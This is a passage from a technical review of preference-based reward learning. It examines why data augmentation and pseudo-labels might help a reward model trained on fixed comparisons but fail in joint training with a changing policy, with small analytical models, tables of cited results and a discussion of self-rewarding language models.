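With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step in the states the current policy visits can become a value error of as much as 1. This bound doesn't account for errors in other states, including those the policy will visit later in training. Hu and colleagues offer it as intuition and don't claim that it is tight.

QPA averaged higher than both PEBBLE and SURF on all nine tasks in the main experiments. Its return was 25% higher than PEBBLE's on the cheetah and 21% higher on Humanoid stand, two tasks where SURF had trailed PEBBLE. On the robot-arm tasks, it led PEBBLE by five to seven percentage points, which is small given how much success varied between runs. It also learned faster than PEBBLE from 100 human comparisons on the cheetah.

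Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire history made QPA worse, despite the variety older clips might add for the reward model. Training the critic only on uniformly sampled experience also hurt performance. Hybrid replay alone gave slight gains in some tasks, but combining it with recent queries helped most.

QPA trains on all comparisons, old and new, with equal weight and the same number of crops for each, so after ten equal rounds the latest round still supplies 10% of the data. Its success suggests that the choice of new queries matters a great deal even when their share of the dataset stays the same. It also shows that a method can use cropping and still keep up with a changing policy.

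### When invented comparisons go out of date

Sometimes no judge is available once the policy starts training. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) studied an agent that acts in a live simulator but has only comparisons of recorded behaviour, with 1,225 comparisons for each of seven tasks. In Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, the recordings showed the arm near the cylinder, but a new agent waved the arm about elsewhere. The learned reward could not rank the agent's own early trajectories, and the trained policy performed far worse than a random one.

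Their solution adds "virtual preferences", which are comparisons that nobody made and that rank every recorded step above every step by the agent. These cover the agent's new behaviour automatically, because one side of each pair comes from its replay buffer. But the assumption that recorded steps are better stops being true when the agent performs better than the recordings.

A second version therefore learns how reliable each virtual preference is. One of its inputs is when the agent produced the behaviour, since later behaviour is more likely to beat the recordings. The table compares the two versions on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches an agent fully trained on the true reward.

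| Task | Recordings | Real comparisons only | With virtual preferences | With learned reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.23 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

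Simple virtual preferences worked on Pusher and Ant, where the original reward had failed. On Hopper they cut the score from 0.73 to 0.31, almost exactly the level of the recordings. This makes sense because the preferences train the reward model to favour the recordings even after the agent has become better than them. On six tasks the agent ended up close to the recordings' level, and on Walker2d it did even worse.

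Learning the reliability improved six of the seven scores, but it required many real comparisons. With 300 comparisons instead of 1,225, the HalfCheetah score fell from 0.76 to 0.14. The full method also starts by imitating the recordings, so the reliability estimates may not explain all of the improvement.

### Value estimates from an earlier reward

The reward model also changes during training. After each change, the critic's estimates of long-run reward are still based on the previous version. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) still relabels the replay buffer to correct the stored rewards, but relabelling does not correct the critic's estimates.

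Suppose an agent can stay in one position forever, and the reward model scores each step there at 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the position is worth 0.6/0.01 = 60. The judge then marks it down, and the new score is −0.2 per step, so the correct value is −20. The critic's next target is −0.2 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.2, barely below the old value. Even if the critic fits every target perfectly, its estimate takes 138 updates to fall below zero.

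Soft actor-critic is slower still, because it computes targets from a delayed copy of the critic to keep training stable. With Hu and colleagues' settings, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update, and the estimate would stay positive for about 55,000 updates. PEBBLE's Walker runs changed the reward every 20,000 steps, so at one update per step the reward would change twice more before the critic caught up. This is an extreme case, since the agent never leaves the position. The critic recovers much faster when the consequences of a choice last only a few steps.

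Ackermann and colleagues observed this problem. They reset their value estimates whenever they replaced the reward model, and the estimates remained inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 training samples. Retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples produced significantly worse policies than retraining it every 100,000. According to their theory, it is better to train a new reward model after every policy update, but value estimates can only become accurate if the reward stays fixed for a while.

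A similar problem arises when a language model adjusts the reward for a team of agents after each episode. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward can change faster than the value estimates can adapt, so the agents may be penalised for what they have just learned. How large the resulting error can be for a given speed of change and age of stored experience is still an open theoretical problem.

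Augmentation could help by making successive reward models more alike, which leaves the critic less to relearn. It could also hurt by making a wrong reward larger and more confident, so that a later correction is more abrupt. The results reported for augmentation in joint training include how well policies did, but not how much the reward changed between updates.

One way to soften abrupt changes is loss smoothing, which is unrelated to label smoothing. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start each new phase of training with a mixture of the old and new objectives:

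J = (1 − α) · J(old) + α · J(new)

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. For reinforcement learning, the researchers stored a batch of the critic's old targets and mixed the loss on those with the loss on the new targets. This helped on five of six tasks with TD3 and 15 of 18 with PPO, and sometimes nearly doubled performance. They call the evidence exploratory because they had to tune where one phase ends and the next begins. In their image-classification tests, smoothing for too long tied the network to outdated data and worsened its performance.

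None of those tasks used a reward learned from comparisons. In joint training, an old target may contain the mistake the judge has just corrected. In the example above, where the step's score drops from 0.6 to −0.2, an equal mixture of the two is still positive, at 0.2. The mixture turns negative only when α passes 0.75, so for most of the transition the policy would still be rewarded for behaviour the judge had marked down.

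### Should older comparisons count for less?

If old comparisons outweigh new ones, an obvious remedy is to give the old ones less weight. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one after it. After ten rounds, the newest has just over 50% of the total weight, barely enough to reverse the slope in the leaning example. But the estimate from all ten rounds is then only about as precise as one from three equally weighted rounds, which is a serious loss when comparisons are scarce.

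*Controllable AI* (2026) describes a result in favour of such weighting when the preferences themselves drift and old labels become wrong. Reducing the weight of old data exponentially keeps the total loss from outdated choices within a bound, while standard direct preference optimisation gets worse. A change in the policy alone is a different problem, because old labels remain correct and only become less relevant.

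The most direct test supports keeping old data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models over four rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses in each round. Keeping all the comparisons worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Drawing equally from every round to keep the dataset the same size did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from having more data, up to four times as much by the last round. Even so, old comparisons did no apparent harm in the size-matched test.

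This may not fully apply to a robot that trains continuously. In one of the set-ups Wolf and colleagues tested, the policy restarted from the same base model each round, so it passed through its earlier behaviour again and could still use comparisons of it. PEBBLE's policy never restarts. Still, the usual practice is to keep every comparison. The standard procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds each new comparison to one growing dataset and fits the reward model to all of it.

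A more selective approach would delete old inferred comparisons and keep the judge's actual answers. With LiRE, 100 answers produce about 1,100 pairs. If ten rounds each had 100 answers and only the latest kept its inferred pairs, the dataset would hold about 1,100 new pairs and 900 old ones, so the latest round would supply about 55% of the data. No published experiment appears to have tried this. SeqRank similarly starts a new chain at each update, but its inferred pairs stay in the dataset, and Hwang and colleagues did not test the restarts separately.

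Collecting a few well-chosen new comparisons is better supported than any reweighting of old ones. QPA collected such comparisons for a changing policy. In *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean something similar, which is collecting a small number of real samples where the existing data cover the options worst. They prove that this works particularly well when the data cover most features well and a few badly. In the leaning example, it would mean asking about x above 1, which cropping cannot replace.

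### What the experiments can attribute to new behaviour

No study has yet isolated new behaviour as the reason an augmentation technique improved a reward model on fixed data but then hurt a policy in joint training. SURF's weaker results come from experiments where the policy, the reward and the pseudo-labels all changed together. Hu and colleagues added recent queries, hybrid replay and cropping to PEBBLE step by step, but did not test whether cropping helps less when the queries are old. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, pseudo-labelling did worse than a fixed reward model, but the labels may have been wrong from the start.

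The Hopper result from Zhang and colleagues comes closest. The virtual preferences were mostly right while the agent performed poorly and became wrong as it improved, and the policy stopped improving at about the point where that would happen. But the set of real comparisons stayed fixed, and the paper does not report whether virtual preferences had first raised held-out accuracy.

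## How reward errors and policy behaviour can reinforce each other

The second proposed reason augmentation might fail in joint training is self-reinforcing feedback, in which a reward error causes changes that preserve it. This can happen in two ways. In the label loop, the reward model trains on its own answers, so its mistakes become training data, a problem researchers often call confirmation bias. In the behaviour loop, the policy stops producing the clips that would expose a mistake, so the judge never corrects it.

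Both loops can occur when the policy and reward are trained together using pseudo-labels. The label loop requires pseudo-labels but can also occur on a fixed dataset, while the behaviour loop requires a policy that acts in the environment and can occur without augmentation.

### A small model of the label loop

Suppose an agent can behave in two ways, A and B. The judge's comparisons of A with B have a total weight of n, and a share q of them favour A. The reward model already believes that A is better, so all its pseudo-labels for such pairs favour A too. Their total weight is m. If the model can give A any probability p of winning, its total loss is

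L = −(qn + m) · log p − (1 − q)n · log(1 − p)

which is lowest at

p = (qn + m) / (n + m)

Suppose q is 0.1, so the judge prefers B nine times out of ten. Without pseudo-labels, p settles at the correct value of 0.1. With them, p stays above one half whenever m/n exceeds 1 − 2q, which is 0.8 here. The reward model can therefore keep ranking A above B even with fewer pseudo-labels than human labels.

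A confidence threshold t makes this much harder, because the pseudo-labels count only while p is at least t. The mistake can sustain itself only if

m/n ≥ (t − q) / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Smallest m/n that preserves the mistake (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 89 |
| 0.999 | 899 |

SURF usually draws four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, so m/n would be at most 4 if every label counted equally and A–B pairs were equally common in both groups. Without a threshold, the mistake would survive at p = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.99, training would pull p down towards 0.82, but the pseudo-labels would drop out as soon as p fell below 0.99. The judge's labels would then bring p down to 0.1.

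*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) draws more unlabelled pairs: ten per labelled pair, or 100 for budgets of at least 1,000 comparisons. A ratio of 100 would exceed 89 if every pair passed the threshold, but they chose these ratios because the threshold discards a large portion of the pairs.

Pseudo-labels strengthen correct predictions in the same way. If the model initially predicts that B is preferred, a ratio of 4 with no threshold moves p from 0.1 to 0.02. Pseudo-labels can therefore improve predictions on most pairs while preserving errors on a few.

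### When the policy drops a behaviour

Now let the policy respond to the reward. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead of B by a gap g, and each new clip shows B with probability 1/(1 + e^g). If the judge compares 140 random pairs of recent clips per session, the number of pairs that match A against B falls quickly as the gap grows:

| Gap in favour of A | Model's confidence in A | Clips that show B | A–B pairs per session |
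|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 55 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 5% | 13 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1% | 2.8 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The judge has 55 chances per session to correct a mild mistake, but only about one every four sessions to correct a very confident one. Augmentation can speed up this decline by widening the gap before the judge has seen much of B. Label smoothing might slow it by limiting the gap.

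PEBBLE adds to the problem because it prioritises queries that the model rates near 50–50. A pair that the model ranks with 99% confidence is unlikely to reach the judge, even if the policy still occasionally produces B, but it passes a pseudo-labelling threshold of 0.99. Confident mistakes therefore tend to get pseudo-labels instead of human labels.

In this way, a threshold that is safe on fixed data could fail in joint training. Suppose a fixed dataset has 100 human comparisons of A with B, and pseudo-labels with a weight of 400. The ratio of pseudo-label weight to human comparisons is 4, far below 89, so the judge's labels correct the mistake. Now suppose that in joint training the policy stops producing B after the judge has compared the two only four times. The replay buffer still holds clips of B from the exploration phase, so the pseudo-labels can keep their weight of 400. The ratio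 is then 100 and p settles at 0.991, so the mistake passes the threshold and sustains itself. Even if all four human labels favoured B, p would settle at 0.9901, which still passes.

Giving older comparisons less weight is one possible remedy for a changing policy, but it also shrinks n. If their weight halves every round and no new A–B comparisons are added, a ratio of 4 becomes 128 after five rounds. If a mistake the judge had already corrected reappeared later, it could then persist, though the lower weights wouldn't themselves cause it to reappear.

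This model is a big simplification. It takes the original mistake as given, assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and holds m steady while n shrinks. If clips of B disappear from the unlabelled pairs as fast as from the judge's pairs, the ratio doesn't change and stays on the safe side of the threshold.

The model also treats p as a number that training can set freely. In a real network, the scores for A and B also depend on comparisons of other behaviours, which could correct the mistake or spread it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how errors spread in language models that generate their own rewards. A parameter that shifts all answers the same way, such as a bias towards one value, receives the self-reinforcing signal from every problem at once.

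### Language models that reward themselves

The best measurements of self-reinforcing feedback come from language models trained on their own majority votes. The model answers a maths problem several times, and training rewards the most common answer as if it were correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that the model converges on the answer it favoured at the start, whether right or wrong, if that answer remains the majority answer and every update makes it more likely.

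When wrong answers are more likely than right ones, taking more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 40% of the time. A single attempt is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 11 attempts about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from random sampling error, which more votes do reduce. They argue that a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because it can look as decisive as a right one.

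Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured the loop directly. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times, giving the same wrong answer ten times, the right answer five times and another wrong answer once. The majority vote gives a reward of 1 to the ten and 0 to the rest. Three measures describe the result:

- **Reward noise** is the average difference between the reward given and the correct one. Here it is 15/16, or 0.94, because only the last answer gets the reward it deserves.
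- **Self-feedback** is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward the model would have given itself. Here it is 1, the maximum, because they are the same.
- **Symmetry bias** concerns the direction of the errors. It compares the balance between rewards withheld from right answers (five here) and rewards given to wrong ones (ten) with the balance that random errors would produce.

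To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic with correct rewards, to which they added errors of each kind. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, errors that followed the model's own predictions did substantially more harm than errors independent of them. This is the clearest evidence that feedback adds to the damage done by ordinary wrong labels.

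They also trained the same model without adding artificial errors. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test problems, with 16 attempts at each. RLER is their remedy.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 | 89.2 |
| Model's own majority vote | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| RLER, four models | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| True answers | 93.2 | 95.5 |

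Training with majority-vote rewards raised average accuracy by 16 points, so self-generated rewards can be useful. But the share of problems on which the model found the right answer at least once fell from 89% before training to 60% afterwards. On many problems, the right answer had disappeared from the model's attempts, much as a policy might stop producing behaviour B. Training on true answers did not have this effect.

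In a separate test, Tan and colleagues used the true answers to correct some of the majority vote's rewards during training. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 66.6% when they removed a tenth of the rewards given to wrong answers, and 96.0% when they removed all of them. Restoring every reward withheld from a right answer raised accuracy only to 74.8%. Rewards for wrong answers were also the more common error, so this comparison alone exaggerates the harm done by each one. But rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones in the controlled experiment, where the total noise was the same.

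RLER trains several copies of the model on different problems and pools their answers to set the reward. When the copies disagree, it relies less on the majority and gives partial credit to other answers. After training, it merges the copies into one model. Pooling produced most of the gain in the arithmetic test, where a pooled majority vote alone reached 67.6%. On six harder maths benchmarks, a larger model averaged 37.5% with RLER, 35.3% with the best earlier self-rewarding method and 38.9% when trained on true answers. The arithmetic result was still 22 points below training on true answers, so pooling removes only part of the problem.

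Collapse isn't inevitable, either. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers, and says the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled.

### What carries over to human comparisons

Human comparisons can counteract wrong pseudo-labels when a reward model is trained on both. A self-rewarding language model has no such check, which corresponds to setting n to zero in the small model. SURF always trains on human labels too, and its reward model is separate from its policy. The damage that Tan and colleagues measured is therefore closer to a worst case for SURF than to a forecast.

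Confidence is still a weak check in this setting, because confident mistakes pass it too. Errors that follow the model's own predictions are also likely to do more harm than the random label flips that most tests of reward learning use to simulate bad labels.

The finding that over-rewarding is worse may not carry over to joint training. A wrong comparison raises one clip's total reward and lowers the other's with equal strength, so it over-rewards one behaviour and under-rewards another. The policy then does more of the overrated behaviour, and a judge who is still comparing clips will see it often and can mark it down. The policy stops producing the underrated behaviour, so the judge no longer sees it and cannot correct its rating. Underrating may therefore be the more persistent error when a judge is present, although no experiment seems to have compared the two in that setting.

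Pseudo-labels have often helped in joint training despite these risks. Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE, including plain pseudo-labelling, and all four improved it on Walker and Quadruped. On two robot-arm tasks, poor results came from the three methods that also penalised the model for changing its prediction when the input changed slightly. The results are averages of only three runs.

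Kang and colleagues explain the difference with what they call the similarity trap. Two clips of a car may look almost identical even though the car hits a pedestrian in one of them. A partly trained reward model may label them a tie, and training on that pseudo-label makes the difference even harder for the next version to learn, which they call a "rich get richer" effect. Their method adds a term that pushes the model towards confident predictions. It helped on robot-arm tasks, where small differences often matter, but lowered performance on locomotion. They did not measure the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, so the loop remains a proposed explanation.

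### Reward models that check one another

If a reward model can't detect its own errors, another model might. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models on labels that may be wrong. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels that best fit its predictions, and the next model trains on them. The third model's selection goes to the first.

Passing the labels on matters because a model that selects its own training data may discard the labels that would correct it. If the model is 99% confident that A beats B, a label favouring B has a loss of 4.6, while a label favouring A has a loss of 0.01. A model that selects for low loss would keep the label for A and discard the label for B, even if a careful judge had supplied the label for B.

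Huang and colleagues tested TREND in joint training with a scripted teacher that flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels. On a hammering task with 40% flipped, cross-teaching worked better than letting each model select its own labels, though self-selection still beat PEBBLE. Cross-teaching raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Of every 100 labels, it would keep about 48 correct and 12 wrong, and discard about 12 correct and 28 wrong.

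TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which contributed a lot. On Button Press with 40% of the labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely and cross-teaching alone succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding one demonstration to cross-teaching raised this to about 90%. A demonstration can break the behaviour loop directly, since the policy trains on good behaviour however the reward model scores it.

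Random label flips are easier to handle than errors from a feedback loop, because three models are unlikely to make the same mistake about labels that follow no pattern. Huang and colleagues ran a harder test with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 vision-language model. On the Drawer Open task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for a method that used the labels unfiltered and 40% for the same method with a demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, the rate expected from random guessing, and TREND also performed poorly. Error rates vary with the task and the model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) reports 20–30%.

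Using one model to check another works only if they make different mistakes. In *Co-RL* (2026), two language models label answers for each other. In its equations, one model's improvement depends on whether the other's majority answer is right, so two models that share a wrong answer would still reinforce it. *Dual Consensus* (2026) deliberately creates a difference by making a model temporarily unlearn its dominant answers, then looks for an answer that has support both before and after the unlearning.

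The same limit applies to filtering by disagreement among three reward models, as in *LEASE*. If each model had a 10% chance of a confident mistake and the mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But they could agree on a mistake nearly 10% of the time if it came from a gap in the human comparisons they all trained on, such as the gap created by dropping a behaviour.

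### Filtering labels from an outside model

Labels from a separate vision-language model should weaken the loop, since the reward model doesn't produce them. Filtering can let it back in. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a small vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a description of the task. Their method, PrefVLM, then compares each machine label with the reward model's prediction:

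1. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
2. If they disagree very strongly, it reverses the label.
3. If the result falls in between, it may send the pair to a human.

PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000 on five robot-arm tasks. Without human labels, but with the label filter still in place, PrefVLM failed to learn well. The researchers explain that the reward model had learned from bad labels, so using its predictions to filter further labels amplified the errors. They report success rates but not the accuracy of the labels after filtering, so the amplification is an inference.

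Reversing a label is close to pseudo-labelling. ROVED, a successor described in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), sets the limit for reversal at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. For a label without a tie, the reward model reaches that limit when it gives the opposite answer a probability of 99.9%, so reversing the label has the same effect as adding a pseudo-label with a threshold of 0.999.

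ROVED starts with 250 labels from an accurate judge. Every 3,000 steps it labels another 128 pairs and sends at most 32 uncertain ones to the judge. It matched PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer labels from the judge. Sending random pairs to the judge worked reasonably well, but not as well as sending uncertain ones. SURF made moderate gains over PEBBLE in the same experiments, so the method helped overall even if its pseudo-labels did some harm.

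The judge's answers also update the vision-language model. When the researchers stopped those updates, the policy's success rate rose at first and then dropped, even though the reward model still trained on the judge's answers. An outside labeller therefore doesn't remove the risk if its mistakes stay fixed while the policy changes. ROVED can also miss mistakes that the vision-language model and the reward model share, because it never sends the judge a pair on which they agree.

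### Fresh human labels and abandoned behaviour

In ordinary joint training, fresh labels should break the loop for any behaviour the policy still produces, because each correct label increases n and reduces the pseudo-labels' influence.

Wolf and colleagues found strong support for this in small language models, using a much larger reward model as the judge. After one round of comparisons, pushing the policy too far from its starting point drove its true reward below zero. After four rounds, true reward stayed positive even at that distance, and the learned reward tracked it much more closely. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained.

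However, a better reward model did not always correct a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each round worked much better, with the comparisons combined in the same way. They attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. Such a policy gives the judge little new to compare and rarely tries the behaviour a corrected reward would favour. PEBBLE's policy also continues from one round to the next, although its exploration bonus may preserve more variety.

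One possible remedy is to reserve some human queries for behaviour that the policy has abandoned. The agent doesn't need to repeat the behaviour, because the replay buffer still holds old clips that a judge can compare with new ones. In the small model, a threshold of 0.99 is safe if the judge supplies more than one A–B label for every 89 pseudo-labels. In the example with four human labels and 400 pseudo-labels, a fifth human label that fits the same 10% share would lower p to 0.989, just below the threshold, and the pseudo-labels would drop out.

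Nobody appears to have tested this remedy for reward models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the closest parallel, a method for self-rewarding language models called TTRL-Guard. It detects when correct answers are disappearing from the model's votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over.

Hu and colleagues found that QPA did worse when some of its queries came from the agent's entire history, which is a reason not to query old behaviour too much. But they did not specifically select abandoned behaviour that the reward model was confident about, and the small model suggests that a few such queries could be enough. Old clips can't help with behaviour that the agent never tried, which requires further exploration or a demonstration.

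## Testing whether an offline gain survives joint training

Measuring held-out accuracy takes the least compute of any way to judge an augmentation technique, because it doesn't require training a policy. But a reward model can be very accurate on unseen comparisons and still produce a useless policy.

### High accuracy, poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 correct comparisons per task. They then froze the models and used them to train new policies. The table gives averages over three runs.

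| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm on target. But fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The model gave this behaviour a total reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward.

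More comparisons helped in Feeding but not clearly in Reacher. In Feeding, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised accuracy from 89% to 98% and success from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% and success from 4% to 10%, but true return fell from −13 to −43, compared with −6 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Joint training should expose a spinning arm, because the judge sees trajectories from the new policy. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of retraining. In each round, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

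One possible reason is that few of the new comparisons rank the policy's latest behaviours against each other. With 120 older recordings, the number in the study's medium dataset, ten new trajectories would form 1,200 pairs with the older recordings but only 45 among themselves, about 4% of the new comparisons. The experiment shows that low test error doesn't guarantee a good policy, even in joint training. It didn't involve augmentation, so it can't show that augmentation fails.

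The result of a reward test can also depend on whose behaviour it covers. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions with EPIC, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. In Feeding, they trained one reward model on correct labels and a second on labels from a teacher who sometimes made mistakes. The second model was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on behaviour from policy training (0.164 against 0.130). An augmentation technique could produce the same pattern, so a test needs clips from the current policy.

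A poor policy doesn't always mean a poor reward model. With the largest dataset on a simulated cheetah, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for one trained on the true reward. But the reward model scored the better policy at 816 and the other at 191, so the problem was in policy training.

### Tasks that can't show a difference

A technique may also appear harmless on the many offline benchmarks where, as Shin and colleagues found, the reward hardly affects the policy. They measured how much the reward matters in each task:

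Degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%

T is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst scores among three alternatives: training on a constant reward, training on a reward of zero, and acting at random.

In a medium-sized maze, T was 134.6, B was 44.8 and W was 30.5, so degradation was 86%. On medium-quality cheetah recordings, the score was 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with a constant reward, so degradation was only 2.5%. Shin and colleagues kept the five of 17 tasks where degradation reached 20%. These figures come from three runs of one algorithm, so anyone using a different algorithm should repeat the check.

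In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reward models each trained on 60 comparisons led to similar policies, even though they differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences. Tasks that are insensitive to the reward are probably not the whole reason, because on most tasks, reference runs with the true reward and a reward of zero gave upper and lower limits on performance.

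The choice of measure may also have contributed. The study compared the models by log-likelihood, which measures how much probability they gave to the judge's answers. It therefore depends on confidence as well as ranking. The study then normalised rewards before training the policies, which would remove some differences in confidence. Two models with the same rankings could have different log-likelihoods but train similar policies.

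### Studies that cover more than one setting

Kharyal and colleagues tested their rating method, R4, both with a frozen reward and in joint training. The judge rates single clips, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". R4 repeatedly draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If clips rated 1, 2 and 0 get predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

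The table compares R4 with RbRL, an earlier rating method, by average true return over five runs.

| Setting | Task | RbRL | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward | Reacher | −39 | −20 |
| Frozen reward | Inverted double pendulum | 8,486 | 9,212 |
| Frozen reward | Half Cheetah | 1,746 | 3,638 |
| Joint training | Walker, walk | 77 | 737 |
| Joint training | Walker, stand | 239 | 594 |
| Joint training | Cheetah, run | 111 | 748 |
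| Joint training | Quadruped, walk | 438 | 501 |
| Joint training | Quadruped, run | 467 | 451 |
| Joint training | Humanoid, stand | 5 | 537 |

R4 had the higher average on all three tasks with a frozen reward and clearly led on four of the six in joint training. The methods did about equally well on the other two, both Quadruped tasks, so there is no sign that R4's advantage reversed. But the two settings used different tasks, and R4 had its own feedback schedule and way of choosing clips in joint training, so the comparison can't show how well the advantage carried over.

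The feedback schedule can also favour one method by accident. R4 benefited slightly from collecting more feedback early in training and less later. The baseline methods performed about the same or worse when Kharyal and colleagues gave them this schedule, so the main results use the baselines' usual even schedule for those methods. Imposing R4's schedule on every method could have exaggerated its lead.

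Kharyal and colleagues measured reward quality with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the formula as

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the learned reward and the judge rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only in the judge's answers. Without ties, the coefficient equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

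On the cheetah task, PEBBLE's reward had an alignment coefficient of 0.88 and R4's had 0.60, equivalent to accuracies of 94% and 80% if there were no ties. But R4's policy earned a return of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. One possible reason is that Kharyal and colleagues calculated the coefficient on trajectories from training. R4's policy improved faster, so more of its trajectories may have been similar and therefore hard to rank. On the other two tasks where they measured alignment, R4 had both the best-aligned reward and the highest return.

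Measures of ranking can still help people design rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them could see the ranking coefficient as they worked, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared offline scores with the success of real robots. They adapted a reward model using failures from four sources: a person guiding the robot arm, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. The simulated failures most resemble augmentation, because a program created 29 per task by altering one successful demonstration.

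Averaged over three tasks, policies trained with the original reward model succeeded 40% of the time, and those trained with the adapted models succeeded 60% to 73% of the time. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the policies' success rates were only loosely related to the reward models' offline scores. The correlation was 0.40 with how well the model ranked trajectories and 0.24 with how well it recognised success, and neither was statistically significant. The offline scores did identify the worst reward, which cut success at stacking cups from 45% to 5%.

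Training on ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model's offline scores, but training on 20 made them worse than the original model's. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also trained for longer when they had more data, so they could not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The reward model stayed frozen while the policies trained, so these results don't cover joint training.

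Direct comparisons of several augmentation techniques are rare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites one by Park and colleagues, who used joint training to compare cropping with changes to the states. *PrefO2O* transfers a reward model from offline data to online learning and includes a test that uses only pseudo-labels generated online. That test measures the value of the transfer, not whether the same technique behaves differently offline and online.

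No published study appears to have tested several augmentation techniques both on fixed comparisons and in joint training. None appears to show clearly that a technique can improve a reward model on fixed data but worsen the policy in joint training on the same task.

### How to test a technique

The following procedure would test for a reversal and help to identify its cause. It combines checks from these studies with some new ones.

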